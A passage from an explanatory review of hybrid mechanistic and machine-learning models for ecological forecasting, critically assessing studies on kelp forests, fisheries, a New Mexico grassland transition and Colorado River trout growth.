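The hybrid was better at predicting how many species would survive in the smaller communities, but it predicted too few survivors in the larger ones. Both neural methods also gave narrower uncertainty intervals than ARIMA. The study presents this as an advantage but does not report how often the intervals contained the true values, so they may simply have been too narrow. The models were tested on later steps of the same system, where temperature kept changing but its effect on each species did not, so the test did not cover the kind of change that matters most here.

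#### Reefs, fisheries and a desert grassland

Ecological records are noisy, and a model that fits this noise will learn the wrong dynamics. In *Recovering complex ecological dynamics from time series using state-space universal dynamic equations*, Buckner, Meunier and colleagues addressed this by separating observation error, which makes a count differ from the true population, from process error, which makes the true population differ from the equation's prediction. Their training method estimates the true populations along with the network's weights.

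They compared these models with a linear time-series model and a form of state-space reconstruction. On a simulated food chain with chaotic dynamics, a purely neural version had the lowest average absolute error when noise was low, but a few very bad forecasts gave it a higher squared error than the other models.

The known terms helped more with explanation than with forecasting. In a simulated kelp forest, urchins graze more heavily when kelp becomes scarce, so the reef can switch abruptly from kelp to bare rock. The hybrid found this threshold more reliably when the researchers gave it the correct growth rate of kelp, and a purely neural model mostly failed to find it. The hybrid still forecast only about as well as the linear model. When the training series stayed in one state, the hybrid sometimes found no link between kelp and grazing. The rules of the simulation never changed, so this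 did not test conditional shift.

The researchers also forecast two Pacific fisheries, using an indicator of whether each year came before or after new regulations in the early 1990s. For cowcod, a purely neural model, not the hybrid, was the most accurate five to ten years ahead. The indicator could represent only the two sets of rules in the record, so the models could not account for a third.

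The hardest test used plant records from the Jornada Experimental Range in New Mexico, where drought in the 1950s helped turn grassland into shrubland. When Buckner and colleagues withheld the years of this shift from training, the hybrid models did have to forecast conditions outside their training data, and their advantage over the linear model and state-space reconstruction was greatest. This is the best evidence here that hybrids can help forecast an unfamiliar regime, although it comes from one transition at one site.

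Even there, the more flexible of two hybrid models generally forecast better. That model specified only that plants compete for space and left the network to learn how they interact. The second model also specified how grass helps rain soak into the soil, and it gave steadier estimates of the rainfall at which grassland collapses. A manager who wants to know how close that threshold is might prefer the second model, despite its less accurate forecasts. With hindsight, the researchers could also draw on later research into how such grasslands change.

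Buckner and colleagues found that adding known functions mostly reduced forecast skill across their examples. This is a serious problem for the simplest argument for hybrid models. However, most of their tests used conditions governed by rules already reflected in the training data, where a flexible network needs added structure less.

#### Trout growth in the Colorado River

Fulton and Lyu (2026), in *Integrating biological and machine learning models for rainbow trout growth*, combined biology and machine learning in a different way. Their data were 9,798 records of trout caught, measured, released and caught again between 2012 and 2021. The biological model was the von Bertalanffy growth equation,

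L₂ = L₁ + (L∞ − L₁)(1 − e^(−kt)),

where L₁ is the length at release, L₂ the length at recapture t years later, L∞ the maximum length and k the growth rate. With L∞ = 500 mm and k = 0.5, a 200 mm fish would reach 318 mm in a year. Fulton and Lyu let k depend on conditions such as water temperature and the amount of trout in the river.

Their hybrid is a stacked model, which fits the growth equation and XGBoost separately, then combines the two predictions with a linear regression. The table shows each model's error and the estimated probability that the stacked model is more accurate.

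| Model | RMSE (mm) | Probability that the stack has a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Stack of growth equation and XGBoost | 15.96 | – |
| XGBoost | 16.14 | 51% |
| Growth equation with environmental inputs | 16.82 | 53% |
| Random forest | 18.40 | 59% |
| Neural network | 18.47 | 60% |
| Bayesian linear regression | 25.72 | 78% |

The stack's error is 0.18 mm lower than XGBoost's, and Fulton and Lyu estimate that the two models are about equally likely to be the better one. They also report an error reduction of more than 80%, but that is relative to a growth equation without environmental inputs, which had an error of 86 mm. Although the equation started from each fish's length at release, it did no better than predicting the average length for every fish. Improving on such a weak baseline is little evidence that combining models helps.

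Once the growth equation had environmental inputs, it came within 1 mm of the stack. Those inputs mattered far more than the choice between a biological equation and boosted trees, at least under familiar conditions.

Fulton and Lyu randomly assigned 70% of the records to training and 30% to testing, so both sets covered the same river and years, and the test did not measure performance under new conditions. The records lacked reliable identifiers for individual fish, so some fish may have appeared in both sets. The inputs also included indicators for the years of release and recapture, which give a model no information about years outside the record.

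A stack also has less structure to guide its predictions under new conditions than a universal differential equation. If the river became warmer than in any training year, XGBoost would predict as if the temperature were still at the training maximum, while the growth equation would extrapolate its fitted response to temperature. The regression would still combine the two predictions using weights fitted to cooler years, regardless of which model was now wrong.
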